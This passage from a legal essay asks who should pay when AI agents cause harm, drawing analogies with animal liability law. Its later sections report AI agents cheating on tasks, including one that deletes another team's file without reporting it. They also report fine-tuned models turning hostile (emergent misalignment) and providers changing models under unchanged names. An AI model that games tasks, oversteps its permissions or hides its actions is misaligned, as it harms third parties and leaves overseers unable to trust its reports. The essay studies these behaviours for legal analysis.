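Under South African law, an animal's owner is liable, and *Barking up the Wrong Tree* notes that merely having control of the animal is not enough to make someone liable. Victims may therefore sue the wrong person. When Gideon Gerber sued a neighbour for 2.4 million rand after a pit bull attack, she replied that the dog belonged to her son and was only staying with her while he looked for work elsewhere, according to Business Report's *Owner of pit bull that bit neighbour not negligent*.

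The developer, the deployer and the user each control part of an AI agent's behaviour, though only the deployer can usually switch the agent off.

The user is the weakest candidate. Someone who types a request into a company's chatbot is much like Muller, who had a limited task and no general control. A person who runs an agent on her own computer and decides what it may do has more control, but she is a deployer as well as a user.

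That leaves the developer and the deployer, and the law could divide responsibility between them in three ways. The first is to make one of them solely liable. The developer often still owns the weights, so a rule based on ownership would make it liable, but it would then pay for harm caused by permissions that a deployer had foolishly granted. The deployer is easier for a victim to identify, chose to use the agent, and benefits from its work. But it can't inspect or correct the dispositions that training produced. It could ask the developer to promise to cover losses they cause, though a small firm buying on standard terms probably wouldn't get that promise.

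The law could instead make them jointly liable. The judge in *Muller* did this with the couple who owned Bentley, so Muller could recover her full damages from either, and payment by one would release the other from her claim. In the cold-room case, the neighbour would not have to find out whether the fault lay in the model's weights or in the wholesaler's instructions. The main drawback is that the developer could be sued over every deployment of its model, including badly run ones. It would probably pass the cost on to careful customers, though a developer that gives its weights away has no customers to charge.

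The third possibility is that responsibility shifts, as it did from Lever to Cohen. The person in control then pays, which seems fair, but each company has a reason to say that the other had taken over. Shifting responsibility also replaces strict liability with negligence. If the developer were treated as the owner and *Lever* applied, responsibility would pass to the wholesaler only if it had been negligent. It had not been, so the developer would pay. If handing over control alone released the developer, the neighbour would have only a negligence claim against a careful wholesaler, and he would lose.

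Joint liability seems best for the victim's claim, and the two companies can then use the idea of shifting responsibility to divide the loss between them. The deployer would bear it if the harm came from the permissions it granted or from its own fine-tuning, and the developer would bear it if the unaltered version does the same thing in other sensible deployments. If nobody can tell which company's part caused the harm, they would have to share the loss, but the neighbour would already have been paid for his spoiled stock.

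## Wild and domestic: liability for typical danger

Making the developer and the deployer jointly liable helps a victim only when the agent has acted out of character, because an anomaly rule does not cover harm that is typical of the agent's kind. The rule therefore covers less when the kind is more dangerous.

Suppose two companies sell agents that water greenhouses at night. The first company's agents flood a neighbour about once in 10,000 nights, and the second's about once in 20. Over 100,000 nights, the first product causes about 10 floods and the second about 5,000. On the statistical reading, if each product is its own class, only the victims of the first product's floods recover their losses.

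Animals raise the same problem, since a lion that mauls a visitor is acting according to its nature. Most legal systems with rules about animals have therefore added other remedies for typical harm.

### What animals naturally do

Ulpian excluded wild beasts from the *actio de pauperie*. He added that if a bear escaped and hurt someone, the victim could not sue its former owner, because a wild animal belongs to nobody once it gets away. Under this rule alone, a person hurt by a bear had less legal protection than one hurt by a mule.

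An edict of the aediles, the officials in charge of streets and markets, partly made up for this. It banned keeping dogs, boars, wolves, bears, panthers or lions where people commonly passed. The keeper owed 200 gold coins if the animal killed a free person, whatever the judge thought fair if it injured one, and double the loss for other damage. Liability depended on where he kept the animal, not on whether it had acted against its nature.

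Tame animals can also cause damage by acting according to their nature. Cattle naturally graze, so a farmer whose crops they ate could hardly say that they had acted *contra naturam*. The Twelve Tables gave him a separate action against the owner of animals that grazed on his land, and South African law still recognizes this action.

English law has a similar patchwork. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it does, regardless of whether the animal behaved normally or what the keeper knew about it. The keeper still has some defences, such as that the victim accepted the risk. The Act also makes keepers strictly liable for livestock that stray and damage someone's land or property, and for dogs that kill or injure livestock. It is normal for cows to wander and for dogs to chase sheep, so keepers would often have escaped liability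 if the Act had required the animal to behave abnormally for its species.

### Unpredictable animals and forewarned oxen

German law bases liability on the danger typical of animals in general. Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper pay when an animal kills or injures someone or damages property, but the courts limit this to harm caused by that typical danger. They find the danger mainly in the unpredictability of animal behaviour, so the rule covers harm caused by a horse that shies but not by one that goes exactly where its rider steers it.

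The victim does not have to show that the animal acted contrary to its nature. German courts used to excuse the keeper when an animal had merely followed its natural drives, but the Federal Court of Justice gave up that view in 1976, in a case about an unwanted mating between two dogs.

Since 1908, the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his occupation or livelihood has been able to escape liability by proving that he supervised the animal with proper care, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. This exception protects farmers, as Connecticut's law on horses does. It would be a poor model for AI, because businesses use most of the agents that can do serious damage. The food wholesaler in the cold-room case, for example, would escape liability because it was careful.

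Jewish law treats out-of-character behaviour as a reason for leniency. The Book of Exodus distinguishes an ox that gores another man's ox for the first time from one already known to gore. In the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, the owner of an ox with no record of goring pays half the damage, and never more than the goring ox is worth. Once witnesses have warned him about three gorings, the ox is "forewarned" and the owner pays in full.

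An ox's owner pays in full from the first time for harm that comes naturally to the animal, such as eating a neighbour's crops or trampling them as it walks. The Mishnah also treats wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes as always forewarned. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed about tamed animals other than snakes.

The rabbis of the Talmud disagreed about why the owner pays half. Rav Papa thought that people cannot assume an ordinary ox is safe, so the owner should owe full damages, but the law spares him half because nobody has warned him yet. Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, thought that people can assume it is safe, so the owner should owe nothing, and the half payment is a fine to make him guard his ox better.

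The same disagreement could arise over an AI agent with a clean record. If people can safely assume that such agents behave well, the agent's first harmful act is bad luck for everyone involved. If they cannot, the companies behind it were already exposing other people to a risk. South African courts would side with the victim in either case if they applied their reasoning about dogs, which is that people should be able to rely on them to behave.

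A warning covers only the behaviour it was about. If an ox is forewarned about goring on the Sabbath, its owner still pays only half the damages when it gores on a weekday. Likewise, three reports that an agent deletes files when a disk is full would be a warning only about that behaviour.

### One free bite

The common law's scienter rule also depends on warnings. It covers both typical and unusual dangers, provided the keeper knew of the danger in his own animal. An owner who did not know pays nothing under this rule, while the owner of the ox still pays half.

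The nickname "one free bite" exaggerates how well the law protects owners, as the New York Court of Appeals' *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025) shows. In December 2018 Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing a package to Stephen Goodfellow at his door when his 70-pound dog slipped past him, lunged at her neck and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations. Goodfellow testified that he had never seen the dog growl and that nobody had complained about it. But two other postal workers said the dog used to snarl, slam into the windows and try to bite them through the glass.

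The lower courts dismissed her strict liability claim because nothing showed that the owners had been at home on those occasions. The New York Court of Appeals reinstated it. New York requires only that an owner should have known of a dangerous tendency, and growling or snapping can be evidence of one even if the dog has never bitten anybody.

Flanders also sued in negligence, which New York had not allowed against the owner of a domestic animal since *Bard v Jahnke* (2006). In that case, a breeding bull charged and injured a carpenter who was repairing a dairy barn and had not been told that the bull roamed free in it. He argued that breeding bulls are generally dangerous, so the farmer should have restrained this one or warned him. The court held that the farmer was liable only if he knew, or should have known, that this particular bull had a vicious tendency, so the typical danger of bulls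 did not give the carpenter a claim.

In *Flanders* the court overruled *Bard* for several reasons. *Bard* had given owners little reason to find out what their animals might do, let alone to prevent it. It had also made New York an outlier, since by 2015 some 36 states recognised negligence as a separate basis for claims about animals. The courts had already made exceptions, allowing negligence claims against veterinary clinics and by drivers who hit wandering cows, but not by people injured because of wandering dogs. The court also thought it unfair that someone who is careless with a car or a child may be liable, but not someone who is careless with a horse or a bull.

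Victims in New York can now use either route or both. The negligence route follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which bases the care an owner must take on what is normal for the animal's class. A farmer must therefore take the precautions that bulls normally require, even if his own bull has been gentle so far.

Three months later, in *LaRocca v Lauer* (2025), the New York Appellate Division, Second Department, applied the new law to another dog bite. The strict liability claim failed because the owners neither knew nor should have known that their dog was dangerous. The court sent the negligence claim back because the trial judge had not considered whether the owners had been careless.

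Negligence would also fill much of the gap for AI. Language models are known to invent legal precedents, for instance, so a law firm that files a model's work unchecked is careless even if its own copy has never done so. But a claimant like the neighbour in the cold-room case would still lose on both routes, because the wholesaler was careful and had no warning.

A knowledge requirement suits AI particularly badly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises the problem of sporadic misbehaviour. The requirement also rewards companies for not testing, because a developer that never tests for a tendency can truthfully say it did not know about it. The "should have known" standard reduces this problem but does not remove it, because someone must then show what reasonable testing would have found.

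### Animals, slaves or employees

Most writers who compare AI with animals have domestic animals in mind. In 2009 the roboticists Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed treating semi-autonomous robots much like domesticated animals when deciding who is liable for them. A follow-up paper in 2010 distinguished safe robots from dangerous ones and suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for the dangerous ones, as they are for dangerous dogs.

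*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is less clear about which kind of animal its analogy refers to. It compares releasing an AI agent with letting a wild animal loose, and would ask whether the agent belongs to a "dangerous species". Its examples are agents with known criminal features, agents that lack safeguards and open-source models that nobody has tested properly. But it would also require the user to know of the danger, and it illustrates this with a dog that has attacked people near a farm. The Animals Act requires this knowledge only for animals of other species. Adding the requirement to the strict track brings back the gap that the track was supposed to fill.

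Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio think the comparison with animals misleads. In a paper discussed on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), they concede that robots resemble animals in some ways, since both can assist us and we become attached to both, but they think the differences are crucial. The blog accepts only some of their criticisms. One difference that clearly matters for liability is that nobody designs the nature of a horse, whereas a developer's training produces the dispositions of a model. This is a reason to hold the developer liable along with the deployer, and little reason to excuse both.

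The main rival to the animal comparison likens AI to the slaves who ran businesses for their Roman masters. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe six remedies that Roman magistrates gave to people who had dealt with such slaves. If the master had put the slave in charge of a ship or a shop, he was liable without limit for business within that authority. If he had only let the slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, he was normally liable only up to its value. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital *peculium* for AI, which would cap liability in a similar way to noxal surrender.

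Heine and Quintavalla do not think Roman law is a blueprint. They conclude that several remedies should exist side by side, because the Romans added theirs one after another as needs arose. This is sensible, but the Roman remedies were for suppliers and customers who had chosen to deal with the slave and could refuse to trade if the fund looked too small. The neighbour in the cold-room case had no such choice, so a cap that is fair to a supplier may be unfair to him.

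Cursi (2026), in *IA*, rejects the comparison with slaves altogether. A Roman slave was a person, and his master was liable for the slave's wrongs only if the slave had acted with intent or fault, which are standards for human minds. The master was liable because slaves, like his free sons, were under his power, not because the law classed slaves as things.

Cursi finds the Roman model for strict liability in other rules. The occupier of a building had to pay if anybody threw or poured something out of it onto a busy street. People who ran ships, inns and stables were liable for damage and theft by their staff. The jurists justified this by presuming that the defendant had chosen or supervised people badly, and they did not let him prove otherwise. Like the edict on wild beasts, the rule about buildings protected people in the street, whether or not anyone had behaved unusually.

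In a 2020 article, Anat Lior considered animals, slaves and products as analogies for AI, but preferred to treat AI as an agent in the legal sense, with a human principal who is strictly liable as an employer is. Liability would then depend on whether the act fell within the work the principal had given the system, not on whether the act was typical. The cold-room agent was managing a cooling plant when it shut off the neighbour's room, so the wholesaler would probably be liable.

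Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, doubts that the employer analogy works for the least predictable systems. In American law, an employee is someone whose manner of working the employer has the right to control, and it is hard to say that anyone controls acts that nobody can predict or explain. This objection seems weak, because employers are also liable for surprising mistakes by human employees. The employer needs the right to give instructions, which a deployer also has, but doesn't need to be able to foresee every act.

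### Abnormal danger

American law has no general list of dangerous machines comparable to the English category of dangerous species, but it imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement, courts weigh six factors: how high the risk is, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

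Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI pass this test. She mainly compares AI to nuclear energy. In both cases, she says, the creators admit that their technology could do enormous harm that they do not fully understand. A victim would struggle to prove negligence because it is unclear what a careful company should have foreseen.

Her main example is a widely used tool that predicts which patients need extra care and that favoured white patients over Black patients. An anomaly rule might not help the patients who lost out, because this bias was the tool's normal behaviour rather than a malfunction that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The example shows why typical harm needs its own remedy.

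A doctrine designed for explosives may not be the right remedy. Henson herself finds its six factors unsatisfactory for AI, and would drop the ones about common use and place and give more weight to the inability to foresee harm. But common use is one of the main factors that distinguish blasting from driving. Cars kill many people, yet American law still leaves most car accidents to negligence, partly because nearly everyone drives. Without the common-use factor, the doctrine could extend to many ordinary technologies.

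Her proposal also includes an insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act requires each nuclear operator to carry its own insurance. If an accident exhausts that cover, all licensed operators contribute to a second layer, up to a limit. In the most serious accidents, they also give up their usual defences, so victims have to prove only their loss and its cause. A similar scheme for AI would pay victims even when one company could not, and the limit would address the old worry about unlimited liability.

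Rachum-Twaig applies the same six factors and mostly reaches the opposite result, because AI products will probably cause less harm than the human-operated products they replace, become common and be of great value. The only factor that clearly favours strict liability is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Where the AI is used may sometimes favour it too, for example when a machine treats a patient without human supervision. Rachum-Twaig would instead presume negligence if a company failed to monitor its system, build in an emergency brake or provide continuing support and updates.

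Henson and Rachum-Twaig disagree less than it first seems, since Henson argues only about some uses and Rachum-Twaig allows for exceptions. Rachum-Twaig is more convincing about AI as a whole. Some AI systems, such as homework tutors, pose little danger, so it would make little sense to treat every model like a wild animal. However, the prediction that AI will do less harm than people do is about averages, and a technology can be safer than people overall and still have a few very dangerous uses.

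### The argument from unpredictability

If unpredictability is the typical danger of animals in German law, it may be the typical danger of AI too. A defendant could use this against an anomaly rule:

1. AI systems are unpredictable by nature.
2. When something unpredictable by nature does something surprising, it acts in accordance with its nature.
3. An anomaly rule covers only acts that are contrary to the nature of the kind.
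4. An anomaly rule therefore never covers a surprising act by an AI system.

Rachum-Twaig provides the best support for the first premise, arguing that AI-based robots are "by definition designed to act in unforeseeable ways". If designers could predict every choice a robot would make, they could write those choices down as rules and would not need AI. Designers can add a few fixed rules, such as a ban on killing, but enough rules to make every act foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

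This is partly true by definition, because Rachum-Twaig uses "AI" only for programs whose behaviour is inherently unexplainable or unforeseeable. Many real systems are not like that. Engineers often use machine learning because the rules are too hard to write, not because they want unpredictable behaviour. For example, nobody can write down rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, but a good program will almost certainly recognise the next cat it is shown.

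People may be able to predict how often a type of act occurs even when nobody can predict a particular instance. Rachum-Twaig accepts a similar point about types of harm. Perhaps nobody can explain why a self-driving car ran a particular red light, but anyone can foresee that self-driving cars will sometimes run red lights. Rachum-Twaig expects more advanced robots to eventually cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen. That may well happen, but the first premise would then be true only of some systems, not of AI in general.

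The second premise is weaker. A kind may by nature do surprising things now and then without each of those things being in its nature. Every large hospital makes mistakes, but amputating the wrong leg is not normal there. The premise seems plausible only if one describes the act as "something unexpected". If one describes it as "shutting off a neighbour's cold room", it is very unusual for an agent that runs a cooling plant. Lord Justice Pill similarly made the police dog's behaviour look normal by describing it as responding to training.

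English law gives the argument some support. In *Boyd*, it helped the keeper that the racehorse Foxy could shy at almost anything. But Cotter was considering a single sidestep, which is normal for a young racehorse under nearly any description. If Foxy had jumped the rail and attacked a spectator, nobody would have called that normal just because young horses are unpredictable.

The second premise is false on the normative reading. A draught mule may be unpredictable, but De Villiers still expected it to act like a well-behaved mule.

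The third premise is true because it only states what an anomaly rule is. So even if the other premises were true, it would follow only that AI needs a different rule, not that nobody should pay. German law also treats animals as unpredictable, and it makes their keepers liable for that reason.

### A second track for dangerous systems

The normative reading also closes much of the original gap. A well-behaved watering agent does not flood the neighbours, so the company whose agents flood them once in 20 nights has to pay, even if flooding is normal for its product. A second rule may be unnecessary for harms like this one.

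The reply is weaker when no member of the class behaves well. Voet could point to herds of horses that grazed peacefully, and the other company's agents show that a watering system can work without flooding the neighbours. But suppose that every language model on the market sometimes makes up damaging claims about real people, and that nobody knows how to stop it completely. A court that insisted on a well-behaved model would be demanding something that does not exist. Companies would have to pay for every such invention, and the anomaly rule would in effect impose strict liability for typical harm. That may be the right policy, but a legislature should choose it openly.

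For systems that can do severe harm even when they behave normally, the law could add a second rule that makes those responsible pay for all the damage, whether or not the system acted out of character. It would need a way to decide which systems this rule covers, and the law on animals offers three models.

English law classifies animals by species. This is simple for tigers but works less well for versions of an AI model, because the same version can teach algebra in one deployment and control the chlorine at a waterworks in another. A single classification would either burden the algebra teacher with the rule for dangerous species or exempt the waterworks from it.

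The Roman edict fits better, since liability under it depended on where the keeper had put the animal. A law could list dangerous uses, such as controlling drinking water, and apply to any model used for them. Developers would object that they cannot know where their models will end up. But they could forbid such uses in their terms, and the law could then place this extra liability on the deployer alone.

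A rule modeled on the forewarned ox would extend full liability to systems based on what they have done. After a set number of confirmed incidents of one type, the companies behind a system would be fully liable for further incidents of that type until they showed that they had fixed the problem. The Mishnah similarly lets an ox lose its forewarned status if it stops goring. The rule would need a public register of incidents, since a company could otherwise deny that it had been warned. It would also do nothing for the first victims, so it could not replace the list of dangerous uses.

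The two tracks would work better together than either would separately. Under an anomaly rule alone, a company gains by proving that its system is wild. With a second track, the same evidence helps show that the system is one of the dangerous ones.

That still leaves typical harm that is too slight for the dangerous track and that no existing system avoids. Negligence can deal with some of it, as it now does in New York. For harms that are frequent and easy to describe, a legislature could copy the rules on grazing cattle. For example, it could require a shop whose chatbot misstates the refund policy to honour what the chatbot told the customer, regardless of what chatbots are normally like.

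## The kind to which an AI model belongs

Before a court can decide whether an AI agent has acted out of character, it must decide what the agent is an example of. For animals the usual answer is the species, or in England sometimes the breed. Species have four features that make them useful for this purpose:

- Common descent. Horses inherit much of their behaviour from other horses, so what people learn from some horses is evidence about the rest.
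- Slow change. Horses kick today for much the same reasons as in Ulpian's time.
- Many members. There are millions of horses, each with its own upbringing, so one odd horse hardly affects what people consider normal.
- Long human experience. People have lived with horses for thousands of years, so a judge can often rely on common knowledge.

AI models have something like descent. Developers often build a new version on an earlier one, and a fine-tuned variant starts from its parent's weights. But closely related models can behave very differently. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

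Models also change quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, has reports dated 10, 12 and 18 November 2026 on three models in Google's Gemini 4 family. By the time a claim about one of them came to trial, Google might have replaced all three.

Thousands of copies of a model version may run at once, but they all have the same weights, so whether the version has many members depends on what one counts. In the case of Alicia the heifer, the 24 animals that stood still were useful evidence because each had its own temperament. A thousand copies of a model are more like one heifer in a thousand pens. If one copy misbehaves, the cause is chance or something in its situation, because no copy has its own temperament, and so a version has no equivalent of one bad dog in a good breed.

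People have had little time to observe a new version of a model, and repeated testing only partly makes up for this. Engineers can test only the situations they think of, whereas people learned about horses by living with them in whatever situations came up.

### Six candidate classes

The table lists six classes that a court could compare with an agent that has done harm. The last column assumes the statistical reading, which treats behaviour as anomalous if it is rare in the class.

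| Class | Who could prove what is normal | How long the class lasts | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Independent testers with access to many models | Years, though each release shifts the average | Victims of the worst versions |
| One developer's models | The developer and, in part, outside testers | Years | Developers with a poor record |
| A model family, such as Gemini 4 | The developer and, in part, outside testers | Perhaps a year | Developers of a poor family |
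| A version | The developer and anyone else who can still run it | Often only months | Developers of a poor version |
| A fine-tuned variant | Mainly the company that fine-tuned it | Until the next round of training | That company |
| A deployment | Mainly the deployer, which holds the records | Until somebody changes its instructions or tools | The deployer |

As the class gets narrower, the defendant holds more of the evidence. A university could test 20 well-known models, but a customer whose invoices have disappeared cannot find out how one company's agent normally behaves unless the company lets her.

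The broadest class includes models that only write text as well as models that can operate machinery. Most of them will never shut off a cold room, because nobody has connected them to one, so their good record is not evidence of restraint.

Classes based on the developer are easy to identify, but their members may have little in common. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs. The range was narrower for the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, but the worst of them still cheated more than twice as often as the best.

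A version is the most natural unit for a scientist, since its weights are fixed and anyone who can run it can repeat a test. But outsiders can no longer test a version once its developer withdraws it, unless the developer had released it for download. If the law treated each version as a separate kind, it should probably require developers to keep old versions available for as long as victims may sue.

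Even a fixed version behaves differently in different deployments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six advanced models and some 20,000 agents. When given a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Instructions also affect behavior. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on hacking exercises, found that strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned.

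These results are a reason to treat the deployment as the class, since it most closely describes what caused the harm. But a deployment often contains only one agent, so a court would be comparing that agent with its own past behaviour. If a company let its agents see one another's cheats, cheating would become normal for that deployment, and under the statistical reading the company's own bad management would give it a defence.

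### Cheating rates in five versions

Gray Swan's figures show how much the choice of class can matter. Its test score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The tracker itself gives the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal reports the other three. The last column shows how a statistical rule would apply if each version were its own class.

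| Version | Share of runs with cheating | Expected number in 10,000 runs | Result for a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 80 | Rare, so the victim recovers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 410 | Probably rare |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 800 | Uncertain |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 5,090 | Ordinary, so the victim recovers nothing |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6,280 | Ordinary, so the victim recovers nothing |

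Suppose each act of cheating costs someone else $100. Over 10,000 runs, the companies behind GPT-6.2 Astra would pay $8,000, while those behind Gemini 3.8 Flash would pay nothing, even though their agents would have caused $628,000 of damage.

If all five versions form one class, this difference disappears. Their average cheating rate is about 25%, so every victim recovers if that counts as rare, and none do if it doesn't. But this is a simple average, which gives each version the same weight even if hardly anyone uses some of them. If GPT-6.2 Astra did 90% of the work and Gemini 3.8 Flash the other 10%, cheating would occur in only 7% of runs.

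The figures are also imprecise. Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A court could safely say that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it should hesitate to rank versions that are only a few points apart.

Rates also depend on the tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted an action as cheating if the model went outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise or broke an explicit rule. A Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models. OpenAI's three models cheated more often than Anthropic's two, whereas in Gray Swan's tests OpenAI's models had the four lowest scores. AISI and Gray Swan tested different versions on different tasks, so it is hard to say which difference explains the change in ranking.

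On the normative reading, a well-behaved agent does not delete another team's file to finish its own job, so the victims of all five versions recover damages. The companies behind GPT-6.2 Astra pay for about 80 incidents, and those behind Gemini 3.8 Flash pay for about 6,280. Such restraint is possible, since GPT-6.2 Astra avoided cheating in more than 99% of test runs.

### Emergent misalignment

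Classes based on versions become harder to apply when somebody fine-tunes a version, because training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It said, for example, that it was willing to harm people. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

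*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives two rates from that study. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower rate is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences, three times each. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. One sentence began with someone betrayed by a person they had trusted. A copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code counterpart described hunting the betrayer down with a gun.

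GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 other models, each very large, did so in both training runs. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all of them became misaligned on the same test. This is less surprising because medical advice and the test questions both concern people's safety.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough comparison so far, fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 13 sets of examples. It tested the resulting 104 variants for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its score is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 20% to 60%, for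 instance, gives a score of 0.5.

The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for some of its bad answers. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, because it left much of that model's unusual internal structure unchanged. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, while Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. This may be partly because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect of insecure code only above 200 billion.

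*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. So fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

A court could treat a misaligned variant as a new kind of model or as an abnormal member of its parent's kind. Some technical evidence suggests that the variant is still much like its parent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the parent's internal activity on a question helps predict how badly the variant will answer it. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, which they interpret as damage to existing good behaviour.

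Other evidence suggests that misaligned variants form a group of their own. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the internal components that contributed most to the change, and three of the top five were in the same place in every variant examined. But their behaviour is less uniform. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of variants with identical overall rates on the eight original questions. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one kind of bad behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

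This evidence cannot settle whether a variant is legally a new kind, because similarity is a matter of degree. The consequences of each answer are a better guide. If each variant were a new kind, a company could fine-tune a model carelessly, make it hostile, and then argue on the statistical reading that hostility was normal for that kind. Comparing the variant with its parent prevents this argument. It also gives the victim a standard that outsiders can often test, because many more people use the parent than the variant.

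Changes that are the declared purpose of the fine-tuning should be an exception. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a model that gives realistic but wrong medical advice so that teachers can test medical students. It misbehaves constantly compared with its parent model, but it was fine-tuned to do so. If it also lied to students about their marks, that would be abnormal.

Even the comparison with the parent can mislead if the tester uses the wrong settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked as good as those of a copy trained only on correct medical advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful medical advice. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Businesses sometimes turn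 reasoning off to save money, so a variant could seem normal in the developer's test and then misbehave in deployment.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Fine-tuning is at least a deliberate step by a known company. Many customers use a model that runs on the provider's computers and know it only by name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that the provider can change the weights, the system prompt or the safety filters without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually eager to agree with them. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout.

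Such changes seem fairly common, though far from constant. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models over more than four months. The researchers suspected 37 unannounced changes in 29 of the models. Nearly all of these affected models with public weights, so publishing the weights does not guarantee that a hosting company runs them unaltered.

Some model names include a date, which is supposed to fix the version. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers to identify the configuration in use. Over two months, none of the six model names they followed, including the dated ones, consistently referred to a single configuration. A new code does not prove that the model behaved differently, since the provider may only have changed its hardware or software.

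Two studies provide some direct evidence about behaviour. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment run in both May and June on one dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results. The researchers infer an unannounced update. This second study describes a single case, and its result of exactly zero in all eight June runs might also point to a fault in the experiment, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were the same.

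A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in 100% of runs later. Given Kaplan's results, a change that made a model reason less often could expose bad behaviour that the reasoning had been hiding.

Suppose the agent in the cold-room case had run well for a year, and three days before the accident the developer replaced the underlying model but kept the agent's name. The agent's behavior was abnormal for the old model but may have been typical of the new one. If the class were defined as the exact configuration, the developer could change the standard at any time by changing the model, and nobody outside the company would know.

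Defining the class by the model's name would be fairer. The wholesaler relied on a year of good behaviour under that name, and so did the neighbour, who had not chosen anything. The developer could still announce a new version under a new name and explain what had changed. If the developer could not show which configuration was running on the night of the accident, the court would use the earlier behaviour as the standard.

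Deployers could partly protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic tests that an update must pass before a business adopts it. This works only if the provider announces the update or keeps the old model running during the tests. The deployer's dependence on the provider is a reason to make the developer share the liability.

### Function or descent

Every class from a developer's models down to a fine-tuned variant groups models by where they came from. The alternative is to group AI systems by what they do. "Coding agents with write access", for example, would cover all agents that write software and have permission to change files, whoever trained them. The law already does something similar when it judges a draught mule by its work in city traffic, or holds a surgeon to the standard of surgeons, whatever medical school she attended.

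The team that lost its 9,100-megabyte file could use such a class quite easily. An expert would take several agents that companies use to clear shared storage, give each the same files and the same request, and record what it deletes. The team would not need the defendant's private test results. The class would also remain usable after an update, because people will still want agents to clear storage after today's versions are gone.

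A functional class also prevents a company from lowering the standard by choosing a bad model. If the company uses a cheap, error-prone model to clear storage, the court compares that model with other agents that do the same job. The company can save money on the model, but it has to pay for the extra damage.

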